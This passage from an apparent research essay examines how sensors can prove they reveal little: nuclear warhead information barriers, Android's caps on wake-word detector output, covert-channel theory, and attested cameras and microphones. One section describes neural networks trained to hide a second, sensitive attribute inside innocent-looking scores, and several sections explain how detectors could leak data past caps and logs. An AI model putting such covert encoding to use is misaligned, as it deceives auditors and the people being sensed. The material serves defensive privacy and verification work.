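*Information barrier experimental* (Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser, 2018) describes the first Princeton prototype, which was meant to be more open. It used a low-cost commercial board, the Red Pitaya, so that other researchers could study the device's weaknesses. The prototype measured well, but it ran Linux on an 866 MHz processor. The processor, the board's circuit and the configuration of its programmable chip were all proprietary, so inspectors could read the software but had to trust most of what ran it.

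For the second prototype, Kütt and Glaser used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors and runs at 1 MHz. They give several reasons for preferring such an old chip:

- It has so little computing power that hiding extra functions in its software would be extremely difficult.
- Nobody in the 1970s would have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet designed.
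- Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its full circuit, and built a working replica from individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser doubt that anyone understands another processor better at this level.

The argument from age depends on the chip being old. Companies still make the 6502, and a host could also pass off a modified chip as an original. Kütt and Glaser therefore want to find ways to confirm a chip's age or origin, or to X-ray it and compare it with the known design. Both sides would also have to check the two added circuit cards, which supply high voltage and digitise the signal.

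The device works as follows. Gamma rays strike a sodium iodide crystal and produce electrical pulses, which the computer sorts by size into 256 channels. It stops after 262,144 gamma rays, corrects the energy scale using a known signal from thorium welding rods around the crystal, and merges the channels into 12 bins. It then calculates a chi-squared score:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays measured in bin i, Tᵢ is the number in the template, and the sum runs over all 12 bins. A perfect match scores zero. If the template has 10,000 counts in a bin and the object has 10,100, that bin adds 1 to the score. If the object has 11,000, the bin adds 100. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set the pass mark at 100. In a real treaty the parties would negotiate it, because a stricter mark catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine warheads.

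The researchers tested the device with small laboratory sources, using cobalt-60 as the valid item and the same cobalt with a weak caesium-137 source added as the invalid item. They measured each item 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly distinct. At the count rate they expect in an inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, and Princeton Engineering says the designs cost about $250.

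The experiment shows that a 1 MHz computer can do the necessary arithmetic. It is much weaker evidence that the device would catch a fake warhead, because a cheating state would design the fake to match the template as closely as possible.

Someone must still check the old computer's program and stored template. Glaser and colleagues propose keeping the template on punched cards. A mask over each card would let inspectors read some of the holes, such as those that record the total for one bin, while hiding the others.

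*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with no computer. Its circuit has about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and individual transistors, that an inspector can X-ray or cut open. A neutron generator sends pulses through the object, and each isotope in it absorbs neutrons of particular energies. Neutrons with less energy travel more slowly, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in agreed time windows, discards the rest before anything can record them, and shows the total on a row of lights. The raw signal passes through only 15 parts.

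In a test with two such windows, the circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium with a confidence of six standard deviations. The objects were thin plates, much simpler than a warhead, and the test included no fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. Kowitt and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could tamper with the simple parts and that they have not worked out how to check the detector, cables or neutron generator.

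### A detector that never records the secret

An information barrier collects secret data and must then protect them. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a method that avoids collecting the data. The method adapts the idea behind cryptographic zero-knowledge proofs to physical objects.

The 2014 workshop paper explains it with marbles. A host has two cups and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles, between 1 and 100, without revealing the number. The host prepares two buckets, each holding 100 minus that number. The inspector chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If the host is honest, both buckets contain 100 marbles, whatever the number was. If the cups differ, the host can prepare a matching bucket for each, but the inspector has a 50% chance of pairing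 them differently and catching the host. After five rounds, the chance of catching the host is about 97%.

In a warhead inspection, the marbles are replaced by bubbles, which neutrons leave as they pass through vials of gel. Before the inspection, the host adds bubbles to the vials in a pattern that is the negative of the image the warhead should produce. The inspector decides which set of vials goes with which object, and a neutron source then shines through each object onto its vials. If the object matches, every vial ends up with about as many bubbles as the neutrons alone would have made with nothing in the way. The resulting image is flat and contains no information about the object.

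The totals vary a little by chance, but this variation reveals nothing. The counts of added and new bubbles both follow the Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for random counts, so their sum does too, with an average that both sides agreed on in advance.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) tested the method with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium hidden under a cover. The test used seven detectors and aimed for a total of about 1,191 bubbles in each over ten runs. The matching object gave a flat result. Objects with the pattern reversed, an extra steel cube or a missing steel cube stood out clearly. The result was less certain when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 1.3% of the time, so inspectors might want to repeat the test.

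### Objections to the method

A panel of specialists, mostly from Sandia, reviewed the 2014 proposal. Their main objection was that the method shows only that objects are alike, so a set of empty containers would all pass. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, concluded that the method "essentially pushes the problem of warhead authentication elsewhere". Philippe and colleagues accept that at least one reference warhead is necessary, and suggest that inspectors choose it from active missiles or bombers. But someone must then guard the reference continuously and keep it available for every later inspection, and the panel saw no way to avoid this.

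Their other serious objection was that the method keeps the secret only when the test succeeds. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues explain in their conference paper *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that if the object is slightly out of place, its edges appear in the image. If the neutron source fails to run, the vials show the host's entire prepared pattern. Smaller errors could add up over many inspections. Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, and that rejection could reveal part of the pattern.

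The Princeton researchers see some of this as an advantage, because a host that cheats risks exposing its own secrets. For honest mistakes, they suggest a commitment step that would let the host check for a leak before the inspector sees the result. The panel suggested mixing the vials before counting them, so that nobody could tell which part of the image each came from. Both ideas would help, but the panel warned that letting the host withhold results weakens the protection provided by the inspector's random choice.

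Repetition is also slower than in a cryptographic proof, which can repeat its challenge many times quickly. Each neutron measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours. Philippe, Barak and Glaser reply that testing many objects together reduces the need for repeats. If a host hides one fake among 25 objects, a single round has a 96% chance of catching it.

Turturica and Iancu (2023), in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, object that the method cannot identify isotopes well enough to detect a fake made from the wrong kind of uranium or plutonium. Philippe and colleagues expect that neutrons of several energies would help, but their experiment used only one energy. A method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identifies isotopes better and hides the warhead's properties behind a foil of unknown composition. Engel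 and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, acknowledge that this method protects most, but not necessarily all, useful information.

The panel did like the idea of letting the inspector choose at the last minute, and thought it could help other kinds of inspection too. Marleau later helped build a device that uses zero-knowledge methods to protect a warhead's shape. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, report that the device correctly accepted a matching object and rejected a non-matching one.

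### Has anyone accepted such a device?

In 2019, Kütt and Glaser wrote that no viable and widely accepted system had emerged after almost thirty years of research. That still appears to be true. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues called authentication an open problem. Kowitt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no state had yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement. New START expired in February 2026, so there are now even fewer chances to try these devices in a real inspection. The lack of an accepted device is therefore partly a political failure and does not show that a good one is impossible.

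Vavrek and colleagues found a way to detect some tampering. They ran a gamma-ray detector through 100 random combinations of settings, then altered its software and repeated the sequence. In two trials, 38 and 70 of the 100 readings differed enough to raise an alarm. But they warn that a test with an ordinary source would miss an alteration that activates only near weapons-grade material. They also expect the method to be of limited use for information barriers, which typically output only one to six bits.

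China has tried using AI to remove the need for a template. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a neural network on simulated measurements to recognise warheads of designs for which inspectors have no reference. But the network's decision is harder to inspect than a comparison with a template. The researchers withheld specific data as classified, and The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the project had cleared only the first of its hurdles.

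### What a camera could borrow

The warhead problem resembles the camera problem, except that a warhead's host, whose secret is at risk, can examine the device before the measurement and keep or destroy it afterwards. The bystanders in the square also have a secret to protect, but the city holds the camera throughout. They need the assurance that certification gives a host, but they lack the physical access that makes certification fairly easy.

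The camera also runs on a network for years, whereas an information barrier runs for a few minutes while both sides watch. A leak too slow to matter in one inspection could be serious over years of use.

The argument for simple hardware applies only partly to an AI-powered camera. The part of the camera that sends alerts could be as simple as the output valve that Polack and colleagues propose, and they name video processing as a possible use of their approach. An inspector could check that part thoroughly even if the AI model were too complex to understand. The simple part would limit how much the camera could send, but the model would still determine what each alert meant.

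The model will not fit on a 6502. The Apple IIe needs about 50 microseconds to read in one gamma ray. At the same rate per pixel, reading one 12-megapixel picture would take ten minutes, before any analysis. Reducing the data to 16 numbers first may not solve this, because nobody has shown that 16 numbers are enough to tell a fight from a hug.

Turturica and Iancu had to shrink their neural network to run it on encrypted data. The network compares a warhead with a template, and encryption would keep anyone from seeing the measurements. In simulations, the full network took in 5.4 million numbers for each object and was right 93.8% of the time, but it worked only on unencrypted data. The encryption software could handle only a version that took in 750 numbers, which was right 93.4% of the time.

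A larger model is also harder to agree on. Anyone can work through the chi-squared formula by hand to see why an object failed, and the two sides can negotiate the pass mark. A violence detector has no such formula. Its training examples are the closest equivalent to a reference warhead, and a bystander has as little reason to accept the vendor's examples as an inspector has to accept the host's choice of reference.

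Physical zero-knowledge measurement suits a camera even less, although Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggested that it could have uses with personal data. The method hides only what matches an expected image, which the host has to know in advance. If someone preloaded a detector with the negative of an image of an empty public square, the result would be uniform until a person walked in, and would then show that person.

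The inspector's last-minute choice would be much easier to adopt. Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspector supplies several copies of the equipment and the host takes apart all but two. With ten copies, two altered devices would both escape detection one time in 45, but a single altered device would escape one time in five. A city that buys hundreds of cameras could let an outside group pick some at random after installation and take them apart. The group would still need a way to inspect the chips, and it would not detect changes the city later made to the remaining cameras.

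## Android's cap on what the wake-word detector may send

Many Android phones listen continuously for a wake word, the phrase that activates a voice assistant. The operating system's rules limit how much the listening software may pass on, in one case to 5 bits. This is a looser version of an information barrier, which protects one measurement during one supervised inspection.

The Android Open Source Project, through which Google publishes Android's code, sets these limits in its Compatibility Definition. A device must meet the requirements in this document to count as Android-compatible. The Android 13 version, from 2022, contains a full set of wake-word rules, and the Android 17 version keeps nearly all of them.

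### Listening without an indicator

Recognition usually happens in two stages. A low-power chip first monitors sound and reacts to anything that resembles the wake word. The system then has a separate program, the hotword detection service ("hotword" is Android's term for a wake word), examine the sound more carefully. In code published by the Android Open Source Project (2020), the service returns either "detected" or "rejected", and the system relays the result to the assistant. If the service takes too long, the system closes the microphone.

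Android normally shows an indicator when an app uses the microphone. A detector that never stops listening would keep the indicator always on and make it useless, so the rules exempt the detector. In effect, Android limits the detector's output in exchange for this exemption. The detector runs in an isolated process, cut off from the rest of the assistant app, and may send data only to a few listed parts of the system.

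Android restricts the data entering the service much less than the data leaving it. The assistant can pass in an "unrestricted data blob" (the code's term), which typically contains the model that recognises the phrase. The cap therefore has to work regardless of which model the assistant supplies.

### The limits

The main rules in the Android 13 document are:

- A detection may carry at most 100 bytes, not counting audio.
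- A rejection may carry at most 5 bits, enough to pick one of 32 values.
- The service may send data only when the system asks it to check for the wake word, so it cannot start a transmission on its own.
- For each trigger from the low-power chip, the system may give the service at most 30 seconds of sound. None of the buffered sound may be more than 8 seconds old.
- The assistant may not receive buffered sound more than 30 seconds old.
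- The microphone indicator must come on when a detection reaches the assistant.
- The phone must log the number of bytes in every transmission from the service. It must also offer a debug mode that logs the raw contents, so that security researchers can inspect them.

Some further points are only strong recommendations. The main one is that the phone should restart the service's process at least once an hour or after every 30 triggers, whichever comes first. Another is that the service should not send unstructured data.

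The Android Open Source Project keeps all these figures for Android 17, along with the log, the debug mode and the advice on restarts. It adds that any audio sent after a detection must travel one way, from the service to the assistant. It also lets the service send data to the phone's own speech recogniser. Android 13 let the service send data only to the system and a content-capture component, which normally collects what is on the screen to support features such as autofill.

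Android 17 also has rules for the visual query detection service, which can use the camera to notice that someone wants to talk to the assistant. The service may send audio and video only to the speech recogniser or the content-capture component, and the phone must show a notice when the service detects that intention. The rules don't limit how many bytes the service may send. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 16 Compatibility Definition* (2025) extended them to cars.

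Android's byte log lets a researcher with a test phone check how much data leaves the wake-word detector. Buyers of the Halo vape detector had no equivalent. The log is of little use to a bystander, though, because a visitor cannot read it on someone else's phone, and the rules forbid the phone from displaying figures on how much the wake-word detector uses the microphone. The operating system both enforces the cap and writes the log, so a manufacturer that broke the cap could also falsify the log.

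### What fits into a detection

The published code makes it possible to work out how much of the 100 bytes a detection needs. A file from the Android Open Source Project (2021), in a version from about the time of Android 13, sets the highest value for most of the fields:

| Field | Highest value | Bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Confidence level | 6 | 3 |
| Where the phrase ended in the audio, in milliseconds | 3,600,000 | 22 |
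| Audio channel with the clearest signal | 63 | 6 |
| Whether a model fitted to the user's voice made the detection | yes or no | 1 |
| Score | 255 | 8 |
| Score for the phone's user | 255 | 8 |
| Which wake phrase the service heard | 63 | 6 |
| Total | | 54 |

One more field gives the phrase's duration. Its limit depends on how much sound the phone stores, but even 30 seconds, counted in milliseconds, would take only 15 bits and bring the total to 69. The 800-bit cap is more than eleven times that. In a copy of the code kept by AICP, a volunteer-built version of Android, a rejection carries one of four confidence levels, which takes only 2 of the permitted 5 bits.

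At one byte per character, 100 bytes could hold this sentence: "Two people in the kitchen are arguing about money, and one of them says she will leave on Friday." One second of uncompressed speech commonly takes 256,000 bits, which is 320 times the cap of 800 bits. The most compact telephone-speech format in the Android 16 document takes 4,750 bits a second, so the cap would allow about a sixth of a second of speech.

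The difference matters because a phone can turn speech into text. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute produces roughly 15 characters a second, including spaces, or 120 bits. A detection filled to the cap could hold nearly seven seconds of conversation as text, so the cap restricts text much less than it restricts audio.

| Output | Bits | Characters of text | Speech in the most compact format |
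|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One rejection at the cap | 5 | 0 | 1 millisecond |
| One detection, the 54 bits above | 54 | 6 | 11 milliseconds |
| 30 rejections, as coded | 60 | 7 | 13 milliseconds |
| 30 rejections at the cap | 150 | 18 | 32 milliseconds |
| One detection at the cap | 800 | 100 | 0.17 seconds |
| 30 detections at the cap | 24,000 | 3,000 | 5 seconds |

Restarts help because a service leaking something too long for one message would have to remember it and send it in pieces, and a restart wipes the process's memory. As the rows for 30 messages show, 30 rejections could therefore reveal at most 150 bits about anything the service had heard, just enough for "Two people arguing". Restarts do not limit the total over a day, because the count begins again each time. They are also only recommended, so a manufacturer could skip them and still call the phone compatible.

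Identifying a person takes far fewer bits than transmitting a sentence. Seven rejections carrying the full 5 bits each could transmit the 33 bits needed to single out anyone on Earth, and one rejection could indicate which of 32 known people was speaking.

### How the channel changed

Google has both narrowed and widened the detector's output. An early version of the result included the wake phrase as free text. Google replaced the text with a number identifying the phrase, in a change preserved by the e Foundation, which maintains another version of Android and keeps a public copy of Google's code. The result also had room for 50 bytes of extra data defined by the app, half the later cap. The e Foundation's *Merge "Validate the HotwordDetectedResult" into sc-dev* shows that in mid-2021 Google made that size limit configurable, set the default to zero, and added a check that rejects anything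 over the limit.

Later changes mostly increased what the detector may send. Kiridžić's *Merge "hotword: Add background audio signal power property"* added a measure of background loudness, from 0 to 255, to the development version of Android 14. This takes another 8 bits. The system can also attach a note of whether the user is within three metres, but the code does not count this note when it checks the size of the extra data.

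Neither of these would reveal much about a person to the assistant, but another addition could. Chen's *Merge changes from topics "speakerid_api", "vqdr-api" into main* added a speaker ID to the results of both the wake-word detector and its camera counterpart. In the e Foundation copy, a feature flag keeps the ID off until someone enables it, and it is unclear whether Google ever did. There are good reasons for an assistant to identify which member of a household is speaking. But an ID for a few people needs only a few bits, so it fits under the cap hundreds of times over. The rules limit the amount of data but don't stop the manufacturer from using it to identify people.

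The 100-byte limit never applied to audio, which is the largest flow. After a detection, the assistant needs the audio of the request that follows the wake word. The code already let it recapture the sound that contained the trigger, and the Android Open Source Project's *Hotword* (2022) added a list of audio streams to the detection itself. The project's sample app demonstrates this. The tester says "1, 2, OK Poodle, 3, 4", then checks that the same sound samples appear twice in the logs, or plays the recording back in the app.

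The assistant may receive at most 30 seconds of buffered sound from before a detection. Uncompressed, that is about 960,000 bytes, or 9,600 times the cap on everything else. The strict limits therefore protect people mainly while nobody is using the assistant. Once the detector reports the wake word, correctly or not, the main protection is the microphone indicator, which someone across the room may not see.

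### Twenty recordings a day

In 2023, Google's developers wrote a much bigger exception. *Expand HDS API to allow egressing training data*, in the public code archive of OmniROM, another Android variant, shows a change that would have let the detection service send the assistant up to 20 batches of training data a day to analyse and improve wake-word models. The assistant would have needed a special permission to receive the data, and the daily count would have reset at midnight UTC.

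Each batch could include audio and be almost one megabyte in size, according to OmniROM's *Delete the unused HotwordTraining{Data, Audio}*. Twenty such batches would hold about 11 minutes of uncompressed speech, or nearly ten hours in the most compact telephone format. Detections would still have been capped at 100 bytes, but the detector could also have sent these batches, each about ten thousand times that size.

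Google withdrew the plan. *Revert "Expand HDS API to allow egressing training data"* (Sheik) removed the main code and gave the reason as "Deprecate trusted fed-hot", apparently the name of a project to train wake-word models across many phones. *Revert "Add the second toggle for the egress data permission on voice activation"* (Yan) removed the switch that would have let users control the sharing, because the team had cancelled the permission. A release before then may have contained the dormant code, but there is no evidence that the feature ever ran on customers' phones, and the Android 17 rules do not provide for it.

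In the text Yan removed, users would have read that apps could receive "summarized updates" combined across many people. But the interface would have passed audio to the assistant app on the phone, so any summarising would have had to happen afterwards, outside the isolated process. Programmers could have seen this in the public code, but it would not have been apparent to users reading the setting.

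This episode is fairly good evidence for publishing such code, since outsiders can trace both the proposal and its removal. It also shows that a software cap is weak support for the claim that updates will not change what a sensor sends, because one code change was enough to create the new route and Google alone decided to cancel it.

### Lampson's bill

Computer scientists have studied this kind of leak since well before smartphones. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could use someone else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. Among the possible leaks he listed, a program with a memory could collect the data and hand it over when its owner next used the program. Even if the program could neither do this nor communicate by any ordinary means, it could still vary how heavily it loaded the computer,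 which another program could observe. Lampson called this a covert channel.

One of Lampson's examples was a program's bill. The program has to tell its owner how much to charge, so nobody can block the message, but the amount could encode something about the customer's data. A wake-word detection is similar, because the assistant needs to know about it and a dishonest detector could hide other information in its scores. Android's rules address several of the leaks Lampson described. Restarts limit the detector's memory, the list of recipients closes most ordinary routes, and the cap limits the size of the detection message. But the cap counts only the message's contents, not what someone could learn from how long the detector takes to answer.

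The United States Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, classed a covert channel of more than 100 bits a second as high-bandwidth. Many computer terminals then ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal could print it. The Orange Book treated channels below 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings. Removing every slow channel would have cost too much, so it recommended that systems be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

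Android's rules similarly combine a size limit with a log. If the low-power chip triggers 30 times in an hour and the service rejects every trigger, the service can send at most 150 bits, or about 0.04 bits a second. That is below the rate at which the Orange Book recommended auditing. Thirty full detections in an hour would average nearly 7 bits a second, and the rules don't limit the number of triggers. The cancelled transfers of training data could have averaged about 1,900 bits a second over a day, although they would have used an open channel that required a permission, not a covert one.

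The Orange Book's thresholds are a poor fit for a sensor. They made sense for large volumes of secret documents, where a slow leak takes a long time to do much harm. A channel of 1 bit per second can carry 10,800 characters a day, or several pages of text. The harm from a sensor's leak also depends on what the bits mean, because the most damaging fact about someone may fit into very few bits.

### A second answer inside the first

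AI models make Lampson's bill harder to check. In *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (2021), Mohammad Malekzadeh, Anastasia Borovykh and Deniz Gündüz trained networks on photographs of faces to report one attribute that the user had agreed to reveal. The networks reported it accurately, but their scores also secretly encoded a second, sensitive attribute, which someone who knew the scheme could recover.

The attacker needed control over the training and access to the scores, but not the photographs or any data from inside the network while it ran. The attack worked even if users could inspect the whole model and released only its scores for the agreed attribute. The three researchers also found it difficult to tell such a network from an ordinary one, and they left defences largely unsolved.

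This weakens the debug mode as a safeguard, because a researcher could log every detection and see only plausible scores between 0 and 255. It also weakens the case for publishing a model, because people could examine the file without finding the second attribute. Evidence that the phone runs exactly that file would not rule out a dishonest model. An auditor would probably also need to examine the training, or retrain the model from known data.

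Coarser output helps more, because a wake-word decision needs only one bit and each of the two scores has eight. Rounding or dropping the scores would leave much less room to hide other information in the output, and changing a bare yes or no to carry that information would risk a visible error. Designers of warhead inspection devices accept this loss of detail when they show inspectors only a pass or a fail. The drawback for a phone is that the assistant could no longer use the scores to judge doubtful cases or work out why the detector fails for some voices.

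### What encrypted traffic gives away

A message with innocent contents can still reveal something through its timing and size. In *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017), Noah Apthorpe, Dillon Reisman and Nick Feamster recorded the network traffic of four home devices, including a Nest security camera and an Amazon Echo speaker. All of it was encrypted, but an observer such as an internet provider could tell from the rate of traffic alone what people were doing with the devices.

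Jinyang Li and colleagues found a similar weakness on a much larger scale in *Your Privilege Gives Your Privacy Away* (2020), a study of 15.4 million video streams from 211,000 users of a home camera service. Many cameras upload video only when something moves, so a rise in traffic suggests that someone is there. A regular pattern can help an observer, such as a burglar, predict when the home will be empty.

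The same reasoning applies to a narrow detector, even though it sends far less than a video camera. If the camera over the square transmits only when it detects violence, anyone watching its connection learns when that happens. An occupancy sensor that sends a message whenever someone enters a room would reveal more, because the timing of its messages shows when people enter, which is what it measures.

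The standard remedy is to send messages of the same size on a fixed schedule, whether or not there is anything to report. A video camera would have to upload at its highest rate all the time. A narrow sensor needs far less bandwidth, since a 100-byte message every second comes to less than nine megabytes a day, before network overhead. A fixed schedule also prevents the sensor's own software from signalling through the timing of its alerts, provided that a separate and simpler component controls the schedule.

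### When the permitted bit is the problem

A cap's main advantage is that it holds for any model. An auditor can check the short piece of code that limits each field without understanding the neural network behind it, and the result remains valid even if the network is designed to hide other information in its output. The same argument favours a simple output valve on a warhead detector. The cap is therefore the strongest evidence in Android's design that nothing beyond the intended report leaves the sensor, at least while nobody has said the wake word.

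But a cap limits how much a detector sends without controlling what the message means. Suppose the camera over the square had separate parts that made it physically impossible to send more than one bit. The operator could still install a model that raised the alarm when a particular man walked past. The camera would report where he was while staying within its limit, and outsiders who measured the output would see an ordinary alert.

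Repeated use makes this worse if the operator can change the model, as an assistant can on an Android phone by supplying new data to the detector. Each answer reveals at most one bit, but a new model can test for something different, so the answers together can identify someone. Drexler's proposal to ration queries and tie each one to a case addresses this risk. Android has no comparable limit on how often an assistant may update its detector's model. Its rules require the app to give users explicit notice of every wake phrase it supports, but a dishonest developer could supply a model that also detects an undisclosed phrase.

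The bit can also do damage through what it triggers. On a phone, a detection sends audio to the assistant, so a detector that responded to a surname or a medical term would give the assistant recordings of the conversations its maker had chosen to target. The assistant might then discard the request as a mistake, and the owner would have seen only the indicator come on briefly. Because wake-word detectors also trigger by accident, occasional deliberate triggers would be hard to identify. The equivalent for a city sensor is an alert that switches on live video.

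The sealed person detector proposed by Warden and colleagues allows no updates, so its model cannot be changed. A camera that needs repairs has to allow changes, so outsiders need to know which model produced each verdict. The camera's hardware could show this by signing each verdict together with a measurement of the model.

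## Sensors that sign their verdicts in protected hardware

Several research prototypes use protected hardware to sign each verdict, or at least a measurement of the software that produces it. Anyone with the right public key can then check the signature. What the check proves depends mostly on what the hardware measured before signing and who controls the keys.

### Remote attestation step by step

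Suppose a newspaper wants to know which software the camera over the square is running. The exchange has five steps:

1. Challenge: the newspaper's computer sends the camera a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. Measurement: protected hardware in the camera hashes the installed software.
3. Signature: the hardware signs the hash and the nonce together, using a private key that the rest of the camera cannot read.
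4. Comparison: the newspaper's computer checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the hash with that of the published build.
5. Endorsement: the computer checks a certificate in which the chip's maker confirms that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

The nonce prevents the camera from reusing an answer it gave before someone changed the software. The endorsement is necessary because anyone can generate a key and use it to sign the expected hash.

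Many devices take the measurement as they start up. Winkler and Rinner (2011), in *User Centric Privacy Awareness in Video Surveillance*, describe a common method that uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. A piece of start-up code that nobody can change hashes the next program before running it, that program hashes the one after it, and so on. The TPM combines each hash with the value it already holds:

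new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Software can add to this value but cannot set it directly, so a malicious program cannot erase the record that it was loaded. Benlloch-Lopez, Viel-Vazquez and colleagues (2025) apply the method to networked microphones that classify sound on the device. Their design also encrypts part of the device's storage and ties decryption to the measurements, so altered software should be unable to read that part.

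Chip makers differ on whether a signature identifies the individual chip. According to *Vronicle* (Liu, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2021), Intel has supported both signatures that show only that they came from a genuine Intel chip and signatures that identify the exact machine. Anonymity protects a laptop's owner, but it would be a defect in a public camera because a bystander needs to know that the answer came from the camera overhead and not from a compliant one elsewhere.

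Attestation covers only what its designers chose to measure. For example, Bednar found in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) that one cloud service's attestation could not reveal whether someone had added a login key that gave full control.

Attestation identifies the installed software but doesn't show what the device went on to compute. A vendor could install the published model, attest to it truthfully, and generate the alerts with a different program. Proof of execution addresses this by showing that a particular piece of code produced a given output. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The checker sends a challenge and names a function for the device to run. Protected hardware supervises the run and aborts it if anything interferes. If the function finishes, the hardware signs a message covering the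 challenge, the function's code, any input from the checker, and the output. On a sensor, the function can read the camera directly, so the checker never has to see the picture.

### An early camera that bystanders could question

Winkler and Rinner built TrustCAM, an early attested camera, and designed its check so that the people it films can run it. A person holds up to the lens a phone showing a square barcode, which contains a nonce and the phone's network address. The camera reads the barcode, its TPM signs the nonce and the start-up measurements, and the camera sends the result to the phone by Wi-Fi. The phone forwards the result to a third party, the TrustCenter, which has reviewed the camera's source code and keeps a list of matching hashes. The TrustCenter sends back a signed description of what the camera's software does.

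A dishonest camera could relay the challenge to an honest one and pass on the honest camera's answer. The phone therefore displays a second barcode, which the camera must photograph. The same TPM signs the photograph, and approved software accepts this command only through the lens. This step also links the attested chip to the lens in front of the person, which is direct evidence that the input came from this sensor.

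The exchange took about 3.2 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the TPM. This excludes the TrustCenter's reply, which Winkler and Rinner expected to take up to several seconds. Range was a bigger problem, because the camera could reliably read barcodes displayed on a phone from at most 65 centimetres away, and on a tablet from at most 150 centimetres, which is too close for a camera on a pole. The prototype's sensor was about 800 pixels wide. A 12-megapixel camera has roughly five times as many pixels across, which might extend the range for a phone to about three metres with the same field of view.

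TrustCAM was also not a narrow sensor, because it still produced footage of people. It encrypted the parts of the picture that showed them and could give operators silhouettes instead. A bystander could check the camera and learn how its software was handling the footage at that moment. This check required the operator to disclose the software's source code to the TrustCenter, though not to the public.

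### A microphone that discards the sound

Open-opticon, a 2026 prototype, is designed to output much less. *A sensor that proves what it isn't doing* describes it as a microphone that reports only an alarm, a voice or nothing. It uses Arm TrustZone, a trusted execution environment that divides a processor into a "secure world" and a "normal world". The normal world runs the operating system and network software, and the hardware blocks it from accessing the secure world's memory. The detector runs in the secure world, overwrites the sound with zeros when it finishes, and releases a signed verdict.

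The project divides the evidence into three links:

- Attest: the secure world produces a signed measurement of the firmware. Veraison, a separate checking program, compares it with the published version.
- Bind: the same key signs the verdict, along with a nonce chosen by the checker and a counter that must rise each time.
- Verify: the checker tests the signature, the firmware's identity, the nonce and the counter, without receiving any sound.

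The first two links should use the same key. If a different key signed the verdicts, they could come from another program even if the firmware were genuine.

In a sample run, the prototype reported an alarm tone and no voice in about one second of sound, and the checking program accepted the verdict. It then rejected the same verdict in three tests:

| Test | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| Offering the verdict in reply to a different challenge | The nonce did not match |
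| Presenting the verdict as coming from another device | The public key did not match the one on record |
| Sending the verdict a second time | The counter had not risen |

The nonce and counter tests would catch a city that recorded an "all clear" on a quiet night and replayed it during a riot. They work only if the checker keeps sending challenges. Software in the normal world can still withhold a verdict, and without regular challenges nobody could tell whether it had blocked an alarm or the sensor had raised none.

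The checks are much weaker evidence about what happened to the sound. open-opticon's *In-browser verifier · WebAssembly* warns that passing them proves nothing about the raw audio. The argument that no sound left the device is indirect. Attestation identifies the firmware, and people can read the published source to look for code that exports sound. They also need a reproducible build to connect the source to the measurement. An overlooked function, or a flaw that lets an attacker change the program while it runs, would invalidate the argument without affecting the signatures.

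The sample run has a more basic gap, because ordinary software has access to the sound before the secure world does. A program in the normal world takes the name of a sound file, `clip.pcm`, and passes the sound to the detector. Erasing the detector's copy leaves the file intact. Using a file is a reasonable way to test a detector without a microphone, and the project's diagram shows a microphone feeding the secure world directly. A real device would need a microphone driver in the secure world and hardware that blocks every other route to the microphone. *Fortress* (2023) demonstrates a way to split such drivers and protect the data with TrustZone, using components connected by I2S, a common link for digital audio.

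open-opticon is candid about most of its limits. The secure-world software has run only on an emulator, a program that imitates the chip, and never on a physical board. The emulated devices share a published test key, so anyone could sign a false verdict with it. A real device would need a chip that can hold a unique key. The detector is a stub that applies simple thresholds to sound and is not an audited AI model. The project says opening the case makes the device refuse to attest, but so far a command has only simulated the opening.

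An attacker who broke the TEE and controlled the secure world could read the sound itself before the detector erased it. The project also argues that a broken TEE would leak only a number, because the verdict is so small, but that is true only for an attacker who can read nothing except the verdicts.

The design also has a camera version, which reports whether a room is empty or occupied and counts the occupied regions of the picture. The same checking program handles both versions. This suggests that the signing and checking parts could also work with a violence detector, although the detector would be far larger and harder to audit.

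Changed firmware produces a different measurement, so a checker would notice an update, but the measurement does not determine who may approve the new version. open-opticon also keeps a transparency log of device endorsements, and independent witnesses refuse to sign the log if someone has rewritten its history. This makes it harder to show different people different lists of genuine devices, but a properly listed device could still receive an update that bystanders would reject.

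### Locking the sensor against other software

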